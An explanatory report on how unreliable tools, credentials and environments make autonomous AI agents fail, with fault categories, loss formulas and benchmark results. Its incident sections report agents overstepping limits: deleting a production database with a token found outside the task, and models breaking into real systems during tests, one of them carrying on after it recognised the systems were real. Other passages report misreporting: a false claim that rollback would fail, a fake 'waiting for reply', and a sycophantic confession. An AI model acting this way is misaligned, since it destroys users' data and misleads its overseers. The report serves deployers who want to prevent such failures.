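# Deploying autonomous software agents in unreliable environments: how weak systems cause failures and how to limit the damage

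## Agents, environments and faults: the basic terms

An autonomous software agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next action. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a database query, a payment service or a file store. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and run routine office work. In most of these jobs, the agent depends on systems that other people built and that sometimes break. When one breaks, the agent may stop, find another way, or carry on with wrong information and make an expensive mistake.

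Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* contrasts agents with workflows, in which a programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance. The difference matters most when something breaks. After a timeout, a workflow does whatever the programmer specified, if anything, whereas in an agent the model chooses the next step during the run, based on the text the tool returned.

### One task, step by step

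Suppose a customer writes to an online lamp shop to say that the lamp in order 4417 arrived broken. The shop's rule is to send a replacement if one is in stock and otherwise to refund the price.

1. The model receives the customer's message, the shop's rule and a description of each tool. It produces a tool call, which consists of the name of the order-lookup tool and the number 4417. A surrounding program runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next: one lamp, $50, delivered on Tuesday.
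2. The model calls the stock tool with the lamp's product number. The result is 0.
3. There is no replacement to send, so the model calls the refund tool for order 4417 and $50. The payment service returns a confirmation.
4. The model writes to the customer and makes no further call, which ends the loop.

Engineers call the program around the model the harness. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) count the model and harness together as the agent. They scanned 58 failed runs of one hand-built multi-agent system and found 26 in which a model provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent and the harness then output a final answer that no agent had produced. Testing the model alone would not reveal this failure, so a deployer has good reason to count the two together as well.

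The environment is everything outside the agent that it acts on or reads from. For the lamp shop, this means the three tools and the services behind them, the order records and stock counts, and the network that carries the calls. It also includes the written refund rule, the tool descriptions, which are the only manual the model has, and the tests the developers used to judge the agent ready.

A credential is a password, key or token that a service uses to identify a caller and decide what the caller may do. If the shop's credential for the payment service also permits deleting customer accounts, the agent can delete them regardless of its instructions. Production is the live system that customers depend on, and staging is a copy of it for trials. The two are easy to confuse, and a production credential left in a staging set-up can turn a trial refund into a real one.

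The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool's owner runs a server that lists the tool's name, description and expected inputs, and any agent that follows the standard can then call it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the developer kits a month and calls MCP the industry standard, though Anthropic released the protocol and so is not a neutral judge. A tool that follows the standard can still be unreliable, because MCP governs the form of the messages and not the quality of the service behind them. The MCP project's own overview also says that the protocol cannot enforce its safety principles, such as getting a user's consent before a tool runs.

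### Fault, response, failed task, damage

A fault is a defect or breakdown in the environment. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference, explains that when a service fails, its failure is an external fault for every system that relies on it. A breakdown of the stock service is therefore a failure to the people who run that service and a fault to the people who run the agent. The faults discussed here are accidental. Attackers can cause similar breakdowns on purpose, but attacks require different defences.

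Suppose the stock tool returns a count of 3 lamps when the shelf is empty. The wrong count is the fault. The agent's mistaken response is to promise a replacement. The task fails because no lamp arrives. The damage is whatever the shop pays to put things right, plus the loss of the customer if she leaves.

People often confuse these four things, which don't always occur together. If the stock service is down all day and the agent passes the case to a clerk, there is a fault and an unfinished task, but the agent made no mistake and the damage is an afternoon's delay. If instead the payment service pays the $50 but its confirmation gets lost, the agent sees a timeout and sends the refund again. The customer now has $100, but the ticket closes as resolved and the shop's statistics show a completed task. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They class a malformed call that the agent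 corrects as a recovered error, and an unauthorised disclosure of data as a safety failure regardless of the final answer. They add that restarting an agent from a saved state does not undo its outside effects, and that the restarted agent may repeat a payment that has already gone through.

An agent can "mishandle" a fault without being to blame. If it acts on a false stock count that it had no way to check, it has still mishandled the fault as far as the shop's accounts are concerned. The right fix depends on where the response went wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured separately whether an agent treated a bad result as a problem, whether its next action differed from the failed one, and whether it still reached the goal. An agent that accepts a wrong value needs better checks on results. One that notices the error but keeps calling a broken tool needs a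 rule for when to stop.

Agents also make mistakes when every tool works. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was located. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The model made that mistake on its own, but the environment contributed by giving it an administrator's login, which the task did not require. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until something activates it. An excessive permission fits that description well, because it can do no harm for months and then determine how much a mistake affects.

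### Loud and quiet, transient and persistent

A loud fault gives the agent an explicit error message, while a quiet fault returns a well-formed but wrong, stale or incomplete result with no error message. These terms follow Kraishan's, though Avižienis and colleagues had earlier separated signalled from unsignalled failures. A fault is transient if it may disappear on a retry and persistent if it will not. Both transient and persistent faults can be loud or quiet, as the lamp shop example shows.

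| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Loud** | The stock service times out once and answers the next call. | The supplier has withdrawn the stock tool, and every call returns an error. |
| **Quiet** | A cache returns yesterday's stock count until it refreshes. | The refund tool expects cents where its description says dollars, so a $50 refund pays out 50 cents. |

An agent cannot always tell from a single result whether a fault is temporary or persistent. A timeout looks the same whether the service will be back in a second or next week, so the agent has evidence of a persistent fault only when the error recurs. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Lewandowska puts tools that disappear permanently or change their specification in a separate class, because the agent then has to find another way to do the task.

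Quiet faults take many forms. *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, sorts wrong values into near-duplicates of the right item or person, altered attributes, shifted numbers and stale data. In the lamp shop, these might be an order from another customer with the same surname, a lamp listed in the wrong colour, a price of $70 instead of $50, and last week's stock count. None of them looks odd on its own. MCP lets a tool's owner declare the shape its results must have, and a check against that shape would catch a missing price or a word where a number belongs, but it would accept the wrong price of $70.

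Whether a fault is loud depends partly on how the service reacts to it. If the stock tool's owner renames the input "product" to "item", the tool may reject the call with an unknown-argument error that the agent can read, as happened after a similar change in Kraishan's experiment. A more lenient tool might ignore the unfamiliar input and return the count for the first item in the catalogue. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents over MCP, lists renamed fields alongside delays, server errors and denied access, and warns that an agent may silently misread the altered structure. Its separate list of data faults, which carry no error code, includes conflicting values from two tools, an answer to a question the agent didn't ask, and an empty result.

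The message from a loud fault can also fail to reach the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, provides two ways to report errors. If a tool runs and fails, its result is marked `isError: true` and includes an explanation, and the harness should show both to the model so that it can correct itself. If the request was malformed or named an unknown tool, the error is sent separately, and the harness may show it to the model but doesn't have to. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a manual for developers, describes the second kind as one the model never sees. A deployer therefore has to check what the model receives, because an error can appear in the server's log without reaching the model.

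Even an explicit error message can lead to fabrication, an answer that asserts wrong or unsupported values as fact, if the message ends up in the wrong place. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a case from a personal-assistant system that Wu operates. A logging bug saved a web server's error page into a cache of news material. The model that read the cache wrote a confident industry analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models) and sent it out as a routine digest.

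### Expected damage and the worst loss

Three quantities determine what faults cost on average:

**expected damage = rate of faults × chance that the agent mishandles one × damage when it does**

Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 tasks a week and 5% of them, or 50, encounter a fault. If the agent mishandles 20% of those faults, or 10, and each mishandled fault costs $50, the shop loses $500 a week. These figures are invented, but the type of loss is realistic. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through simulated customer service and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, as judged by another language model.

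Repairing the stock service lowers the first factor, checks on results and sensible retry rules lower the second, and tighter permissions and ways to undo an action lower the third. The factors also vary with the kind of fault, so the loss should be worked out for each kind and then added up. Suppose 40 of the 50 weekly faults are loud and the agent mishandles a tenth of them, while 10 are quiet and it mishandles six. The agent still mishandles 10 faults in total and the loss is still $500, but the quiet faults account for $300 of it, although they are only a fifth of all faults. The 5% also varies, since a task with more steps has more chances to meet a fault.

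Suppose the agent also has a 1 in 10,000 chance per task of causing a $1 million loss, the same rate as if it mishandled one fault in a hundred. The expected cost of these losses is $100 per task, or $100,000 a week, which is 200 times the cost of all the ordinary mistakes together.

The average also doesn't show how the losses are spread over time. If tasks are independent, about nine weeks in ten pass without the large loss, and a trial of 1,000 tasks would most likely show nothing wrong. Over a year, the chance of at least one such loss exceeds 99%. The shop would have to watch tens of thousands of tasks to know that the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and if that rate is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the $100,000. This sort of estimate works poorly for rare and very large losses, such as an agent's deletion of PocketOS's database.

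Rabanser and colleagues use nearly the same product, the probability of a violation times its expected severity, and credit it to a 1981 paper on risk by Kaplan and Garrick. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look fine on average. For a deployer, money is a better unit than their severity scale where somebody can estimate it. The scale gives a low-severity violation 0.25 and a high-severity one 1, so the worst case counts four times as much as the mildest, whereas in the lamp shop the ratio is 20,000 to one.

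Older engineering fields handle this by setting a maximum acceptable probability for each level of severity. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A shop cannot demonstrate a rate anywhere near that low for an agent, but it can limit the size of the loss. If no credential within the agent's reach allows more than $10,000 of harm, the rare event adds at most $1,000 a week on average at the same odds. The shop can establish that ceiling by reading the permissions, without estimating how often the agent errs.

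### Quality control around the agent

Quality control for a deployed agent means checking the agent and the tools, data, permissions and tests around it. At the lamp shop, somebody would compare stock counts with what is on the shelf, send a small refund through staging to see whether the tool expects cents or dollars, list what each credential allows, and rerun the usual tests with the stock service switched off. Avižienis and colleagues measure one system's trust in another, which may be unthinking, by the extent to which it makes no provision for the other's failures. By this measure, an agent with no check on the stock count trusts the stock service completely, even if nobody at the shop decided that it should.

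The tests need inspection too, because a test built on the programmer's wrong assumptions about production can pass while the system fails. Wu documented 22 incidents in eight weeks in a system with 4,286 automated tests, and the tests kept passing through most of them. In one incident, a component looked for a registry file in three places, but the production system kept it somewhere else, so the component ran without its filter for five days. Its tests passed throughout because the programmer had laid out the test files according to the same wrong assumption. Wu reports that people reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. That figure comes from a single system, and Wu counted only incidents that the automated checks had missed at first, so it cannot show how often such checks fail in general.

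## What past accidents show about weak environments

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small American company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The accident is better documented than most because PocketOS and its hosting provider both published accounts. It also combined several weaknesses that appear only one or two at a time in other accidents.

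### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a company that rents out servers and storage. Crane gives this sequence:

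1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which is a unit of storage much like a disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a credential that would let it do so and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
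4. It sent one deletion request, with the token, to Railway's API (the interface through which other programs give Railway instructions). Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The whole thing took nine seconds.
5. The volume held the production database. The backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's account the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that Railway's API accepted the request as it would have from any script. Only Crane's account supports the staging task, the credential mismatch, the token's original purpose and the nine-second figure. Crane published the deletion request and the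 agent's later explanation but no log of the run, so outsiders cannot check what the agent had read before deleting the volume.

Crane was also writing in the middle of the crisis, which shows in how he quotes a reply from Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and later complains that Cooper has not responded publicly.

### The backups and the recovery

Crane wrote that Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the data, and news reports repeated versions of this claim. He cited a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The warning shows that the backups are deleted with the volume, but not where Railway stores them. *Empty Pockets*, a commentary on The Daily WTF, a site about software disasters, doubts that the backups and data were literally in the same place. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion request also hid the volume's backups, so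 they looked unavailable in the customer's dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, whether or not the customer has set up backups.

Either way, PocketOS went back to the three-month-old copy that weekend, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Recent customers also no longer had accounts in the restored database, but Stripe, the payment company, went on billing them. Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to clean up.

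Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that it did so within 30 minutes of Cooper contacting Crane. Yet Crane says he had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later he still had no answer on whether recovery was possible. On those figures, nearly all of the outage was spent waiting for the right person rather than on repair.

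Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data" back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) calls the restoration "apparently in full". Crane confirmed the recovery, though neither he nor Railway gave a count of records. So the early headlines about three months of lost reservations are out of date, and the lasting damage appears to be a weekend of disruption and the work of reconciling accounts.

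Other Railway customers can't count on the same rescue. In a later thread on the company's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a children's science-education business asked for the recovery that PocketOS had received. The business had erased data inside a database that was still running, and it was told that the two situations were very different. PocketOS had lost a whole volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot for infrastructure-level events like that.

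### Who was to blame

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" with a token that permitted everything. The Daily WTF thought PocketOS itself bore much of the blame. Each of these views has some merit.

The model chose to delete the storage. When it met an obstacle on a minor task, it didn't report the problem but searched for a credential that nobody had given it and used it on storage it had not properly identified. PocketOS had bought what Crane considered the best model on the market and had written safety rules for it. Abdelwahab argues that a person can distinguish "production" from "staging" even when an API treats them alike, whereas an agent often can't, and that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake where a person would stop and ask for help. All this may be true, but a deployer can't remove the problem by choosing a better model, which only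 makes such choices rarer. Crane left the discussion of Anthropic's share of the responsibility for a later post.

Cursor's software stood between the model and the computer, and could in principle have blocked the request regardless of what the model chose. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises guardrails that can stop commands capable of destroying production systems. He also cites a case from December 2025 in which a user told the agent not to run anything, but it ran commands anyway, and a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug. On The Daily WTF's narrower reading of the same documentation, Cursor blocks unsafe operations by its own tools, but for outside tools connected over MCP it asks a person to approve each action unless the customer has exempted the tool.

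The Daily WTF also claims that the PocketOS team had turned such protections off, but it cites no evidence of the team's settings. Crane says the agent sent the deletion as a direct command rather than through Railway's MCP server, so the rule about outside tools may not apply. Cursor could settle this, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, and Leib was still waiting for comment from both.

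The evidence against Railway is firmer because much of it comes from Railway itself. A customer who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. After the accident, Railway gave the API the same delay. A customer called sungkhum asked about this in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and the reply confirmed that the dashboard's grace period had existed for some time and that the API request had bypassed it.

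The two sides also disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane claims that every token carries full powers. Abdelwahab says that Railway offers narrower tokens and that PocketOS's had the broadest scope available. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A Daily WTF writer tried the page and found that a token's scope depends on where in the dashboard the user creates it, and that even the narrowest kind permits any action within one environment. If so, Abdelwahab's remark that "the right scope existed" is too generous, because a token for managing production domains could still have deleted the production volume.

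Railway has a fair defence for not requiring confirmation. As The Daily WTF points out, most cloud providers' APIs don't require it either, on the theory that anyone who presents a valid credential means what they request. Automated deployment scripts depend on this, because nobody is there to confirm. The defence is weaker for the lack of an undo, because a script that deletes a volume can carry on whether the data is erased immediately or two days later.

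PocketOS, the customer, kept a live credential in a readable file on a machine where an agent could run commands, and it had no recent backup outside Railway. The Daily WTF infers from the three-month-old copy that the company had once made outside backups and then stopped, which is plausible but unconfirmed. It also accuses the company of putting the key in source control, but neither Crane's account nor Railway's includes that detail. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, and Railway's concession about the page supports him. He has no comparable answer on the backups, since by his own account the warning was in the documentation.

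For someone about to deploy an agent, it's more useful to consider which single change would have prevented or reduced the loss than how to divide the blame, though the blame may matter a good deal to the lawyers Crane had contacted. A 48-hour delay on deletions through the API would have left time to reverse this one. If the token had actually been limited to domains, the deletion request would have failed with an error. A backup from the night before, held with another company, would have reduced the loss from three months of records to a day's. A better model might or might not have stopped to ask. PocketOS could have arranged the outside backup and kept the token out of the agent's reach without waiting for any of its suppliers to improve.

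### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking, run a destructive command nobody had requested, and not read Railway's documentation. Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing".

The agent's apology is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, by continuing from the material in its context. When Crane demanded an explanation, that material presumably included the safety rules, the deletion and his question. An apology that goes through the rules one by one is a likely continuation whatever led to the deletion. The Daily WTF makes this argument, and adds that the right prompt would get the model to confess to killing Kennedy. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes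 that agents can also be sycophantic, producing what will appease the user.

The text of the confession gives another reason for doubt. The rule that the agent quotes at greatest length forbids destructive commands in *git*, the program that stores versions of code. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the rule as quoted didn't cover it. The agent reported a violation anyway, arguing that deleting a volume is far worse than the examples in the rule. A reader who takes the confession at face value will wrongly conclude that PocketOS had a clear rule and the model ignored it. Whoever wrote the rule might want to rewrite it.

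The confession is also the only source for the claim that the agent thought the volume was a staging volume and assumed the deletion would affect only staging. The claim may well be right, but confirming it would require a log of what the agent read and wrote before it sent the request.

In an earlier accident, an agent misreported its own situation. In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a company that hosts software projects, deleted data from customer Jason Lemkin's production database. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told him that rolling the database back would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

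### Other deletions

The Replit accident exposed a defect in the environment that is still relevant, though the accident is old by the standards of this field and is poor evidence of how current models behave. The agent was working in development, where programmers build and try out changes, yet it could delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which the agent cannot touch live code.

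A year later, Antipov (2026) reported the same confusion in a much newer model. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data, and Antipov blames the unrestricted permissions that the developer had given the agent. The article's tags suggest that the agent was carrying out a migration, a change to a database's structure. One report is weak evidence about Opus 5 in particular, but it fits the earlier point about the choice of model, since PocketOS's agent ran an earlier version of Claude and the later version apparently made a similar mistake when it had similar freedom.

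In both of those accidents, an agent could reach a live system from what it took to be a trial. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes an accident with the same result but a different cause: the agent worked from an incomplete description of the environment. Alexey Grigorev, a developer, wanted to put a new website on the same infrastructure as an existing one, DataTalks.Club. Claude advised against sharing, but he overruled it to save money and trouble. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and destroys servers and databases according to a written plan and relies on a "state file" as its record of what already exists. Grigorev forgot to upload that file, so the agent created duplicates of existing resources.

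Grigorev stopped the run, asked the agent to identify the duplicates, and then uploaded the missing state file, expecting the agent to finish removing the duplicates first. The agent instead followed the state file, which listed the old website as well as the new one, and issued a command to destroy everything listed. The command deleted two and a half years of records and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon, which hosted the system, helped him restore the data in about a day. The command would have been reasonable if he had wanted to clear the listed infrastructure and start again, and he had never made clear that he didn't. He no longer lets the agent run such commands, and he reviews each plan himself.

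A Swedish television production lost a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge* in October 2026, though an AI agent may not have been the cause. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. Many other outlets repeated the report, including Tom's Hardware in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the whole season again.

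According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4's explanation changed over the day. A spokesman first cited a technical fault, and the channel said it knew nothing of an AI agent. The programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said there had been no "independently acting" agent and that the main problem was a failed backup. By mid-afternoon TV4 had concluded that the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI". Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* reports a flat denial from Lindqvist, but Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says she did not rule AI out.

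"Human factor" could mean that an employee deleted the wrong folder or that one gave an agent too much access, and TV4 has not published enough detail to tell which. The broadcaster and the newspaper's sources agree on only one weakness, the failed backup, which would have mattered just as much whether a person or an agent did the deleting.

### A test environment that was connected to the internet

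An agent can also start with false information about its environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into machines in a fictional scenario. The instructions told the models that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment. In three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models mostly believed these systems were part of the exercise.

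Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this had happened. Four of them affected the same organisation, whose web address matched the name Irregular had given its fictional company. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic began looking only on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic had found all three by the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. The open connection caused no obvious errors, and the models could use the false statement in their instructions to explain whatever they came across.

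The models responded differently to signs that they had reached real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself otherwise, partly because the machines showed a date in 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

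Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The company has an interest in that reading, though it admits that Mythos 5's conduct fell short whatever the model believed. It was also in talks with METR, an independent evaluator, about an outside review. The misconfiguration is easier to judge, since Anthropic acknowledges that somebody should have checked every route to the internet before the tests began and that monitoring the logs live would have revealed the problem sooner.

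The problem extends beyond security tests. According to a later Anthropic report mentioned by Observator News and The Insider, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to an American police website. Observator News adds that the model was carrying out test tasks at the time. The Insider also mentions 20 false visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through the US State Department's site. Tests that involve filling in forms need mock forms that don't send data to real organizations.

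### Why accident reports give no failure rate

A deployer can't estimate from these accidents how often agents fail. That would require knowing how many tasks agents attempted, and nobody has published that number for the kind of work that PocketOS, Grigorev or Lemkin gave their agents. The reports are also biased toward serious accidents. A company that loses a test table and restores it in five minutes has no reason to tell anyone, whereas Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within the week.

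Collections of reports have the same limits. The AI Incident Database's entry on *PocketOS* is based on three reports and uses the word "reportedly". Cyera has counted 188 cases, and that figure needs the same caution. The rate would be about one in 5,000 if those cases arose from a million tasks, or about one in five million if they arose from a billion, and a deployer can't tell from the count which is closer to the truth. As a security vendor, Cyera also benefits when the problem looks large. The count isn't necessarily a minimum either, because some reported cases may not have involved an agent, as is perhaps true of the Swedish one.

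Anthropic's review is the exception because it includes the total number of runs. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But the models in those runs were instructed to break into systems and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, and the runs were not all equally exposed to the open connection, so a lamp shop could not use this rate to predict problems with refunds.

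Accident reports are better evidence of which weaknesses can turn one bad decision into a large loss. In the table below, "unknown" means that the cited accounts don't give enough information to tell.

| Accident | Excess permission | No separation of trial and live systems | No confirmation or delay | No independent backup | False description of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes | Yes, by the founder's account | Yes | The customer's own copy was three months old; Railway held a newer one | Partly: the token page did not make the scope clear |
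| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Yes | Likely | Unknown | Backups saved only part of the data | Unknown |
| Swedish television edit, October 2026 | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, the backup failed | Unknown |
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No, the customer recovered the data | Unknown |
| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | Yes | Two websites shared one set-up | Yes | Yes, the snapshots went too; Amazon helped restore the data | Yes, the state file was missing |
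| Anthropic's evaluations, April to July 2026 | Yes, live internet access | Yes | Unknown | Does not apply | Yes |

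## How far unreliable tools raise failure rates

Accident reports don't show how often faults make an agent fail, but a deployer can roughly estimate this from three numbers: the number of tool calls in a task (n), the share of calls that meet a fault (f), and the recovery rate (r). The recovery rate is the share of faults that the agent recovers from well enough to finish the task correctly.

### An estimate from three numbers

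A call ruins the task only if it meets a fault and the agent fails to recover, which happens with a chance of f(1 − r). The call does no lasting harm with a chance of 1 − f(1 − r). If the calls are independent of each other, these chances multiply over the whole task:

**success = (1 − f(1 − r))^n**

Suppose a task takes 15 calls and 2% of calls hit a fault. The chance that all 15 avoid a fault is 0.98^15, or 74%, so 26% of tasks hit at least one. If the agent recovers from 80% of faults, each call has a 0.4% chance of making the task fail, so about 6% of tasks (1 − 0.996^15) fail because of a fault.

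"Success" here means only that no fault ruined the task. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks when every tool works would complete about 85% under these conditions (0.90 × 0.94). A handover to a clerk counts as a failure in this calculation, even though it may cost the company very little.

When the result is only a few per cent, the share of ruined tasks is close to n × f × (1 − r), here 15 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 6%. By this estimate, halving the fault rate, halving the number of calls or raising recovery from 80% to 90% would each cut failures to about 3%. A tool that seems fine in short tasks can cause trouble in long ones. If each lamp shop task takes three calls, a fault in 5% of tasks means a fault rate of about 1.7% per call. At that rate, 23% of 15-call tasks would have at least one fault.

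The recovery rate, r, is the hardest of the three numbers to measure. A deployer can count calls and error messages in the logs, although this underestimates f because quiet faults produce no error message. To measure r, the deployer has to check what the agent did after each fault, and r varies a good deal between kinds of fault.

### Outages break the independence assumption

The formula assumes that each call fails independently, but real faults tend to cluster. Suppose the lamp shop's stock service is down for a single stretch of about three hours and twenty minutes each week, or 2% of the time, and works perfectly otherwise. The average fault rate is still 2%, but during a task that takes a minute or two, the service either works on every call or fails on every call. Only 2% of tasks meet a fault, whereas the formula predicts 26% for tasks with 15 calls. However, retrying within those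 tasks doesn't help. If the shop handles 1,000 tasks a week, spread evenly, about 20 get stuck within the same few hours, and the clerk on duty has to deal with all of them.

Clustering can also increase the number of failures. Suppose the 15 calls go to five services, three calls each, and each service is down 2% of the time, independently of the others. Then 9.6% of tasks run into an outage (1 − 0.98^5). If the agent cannot work around an outage, all of those tasks fail, which is more than the 6% from the original formula. If the five services share one login system and go down together, the figure drops back to 2%, but any substitute tool that uses the same login is down too.

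A deployer should therefore estimate brief faults and outages separately. The formula works acceptably for brief, scattered faults. The effect of outages depends on the share of tasks that run while a needed service is down and the share of those tasks that the agent can complete another way. The published experiments are mostly useful for estimating the second share, because researchers set the fault rates themselves.

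### When every tool is broken

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and injects faults into the calls. To get a realistic mix of faults, they collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public projects that offer MCP tools and had a language model sort the reported failures. Of the usable failures, 91.3% were persistent, 8.0% were intermittent, and 0.75% were transient. Explicit error messages made up 71% of the mix, silently wrong or malformed results 19%, and delays or missing replies 10%.

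These percentages describe complaints, and people rarely complain about a timeout that has already gone away. The researchers recognise this bias and call their mix a stress profile. They cite partial support from an older study of 520 software faults in American space missions, but only 61% of those faults were the reliably repeating kind, well below 91%. Like the accident reports, the threads give no value for f.

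The experiment ran 25 tasks three times each for every combination of two models, three harnesses and three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. The models were gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two sizes of an open model from OpenAI. The three conditions were no MCP-Injector, MCP-Injector connected with faults off, and MCP-Injector connected with faults on. Another language model graded the answers out of 10.

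The average task-completion score fell by 60%, from 8.08 with MCP-Injector connected but idle to 3.23 with faults. Few agents crashed or ran out of time. Depending on the model and harness, 88% to 97% of the runs with faults still ended with an answer, but the answers were much worse. Among tasks that finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%.

This result is less general than it looks because of how MCP-Injector applied the faults. It usually introduced a fault at the first tool call, and if the fault was persistent, it also affected every later call to any tool. Iannillo and colleagues found that persistent faults accounted for 99.5% of spoiled calls. The number of spoiled calls in a run made no clear difference to the score, presumably because the first one had already done the damage. In terms of the formula, f was close to 100% for most runs. The experiment therefore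 shows how much an agent can salvage when its whole toolset breaks at the start, which is much worse than having a tool that fails one call in fifty.

Unreliable tools lower scores less on tasks that a model can do from memory. Scores fell by only 19% on unit conversions, but by 97% on a task about current trends in games. Handling orders and refunds is much closer to the games task, because no model knows from its training what the lamp shop has in stock.

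### When another route exists

More often, some of a deployer's tools fail while others could do the same job. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. Each task requires a chain of at least five calls, which may include using a delivery detail to find an order, the order to find a return, and the return to find a payment account. The agent can't see the full list of tools and has to search for them by describing what it needs.

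With no tools blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 77.06% of answers correct, and GPT-5.4 reached 51.90%. The models got these scores even though the searches also returned some tools labeled unreliable in their descriptions.

In the harder setting, the researchers disabled selected tools before each task. The agent's search returned three substitutes for each disabled tool: one that produced an error message, one that returned a nonsensical value (such as a refund status of "tuna"), and one that did a related but different job. At least one complete route to the answer always remained, and the researchers told the agent in its instructions that every task was solvable.

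GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to around 30% when roughly one route remained, and to 11.36% when that route was the longest of the original ones. Liu and colleagues compared the kinds of substitute and found that silent wrong values did the most harm, even though a wrong value like "tuna" is much easier to spot than a plausible stock count.

The researchers told the agent to keep exploring whenever it was about to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times per task, but most models gained less than 5 percentage points. A deployer couldn't give this much help, because a live system has no answer key to show when the agent is about to be wrong.

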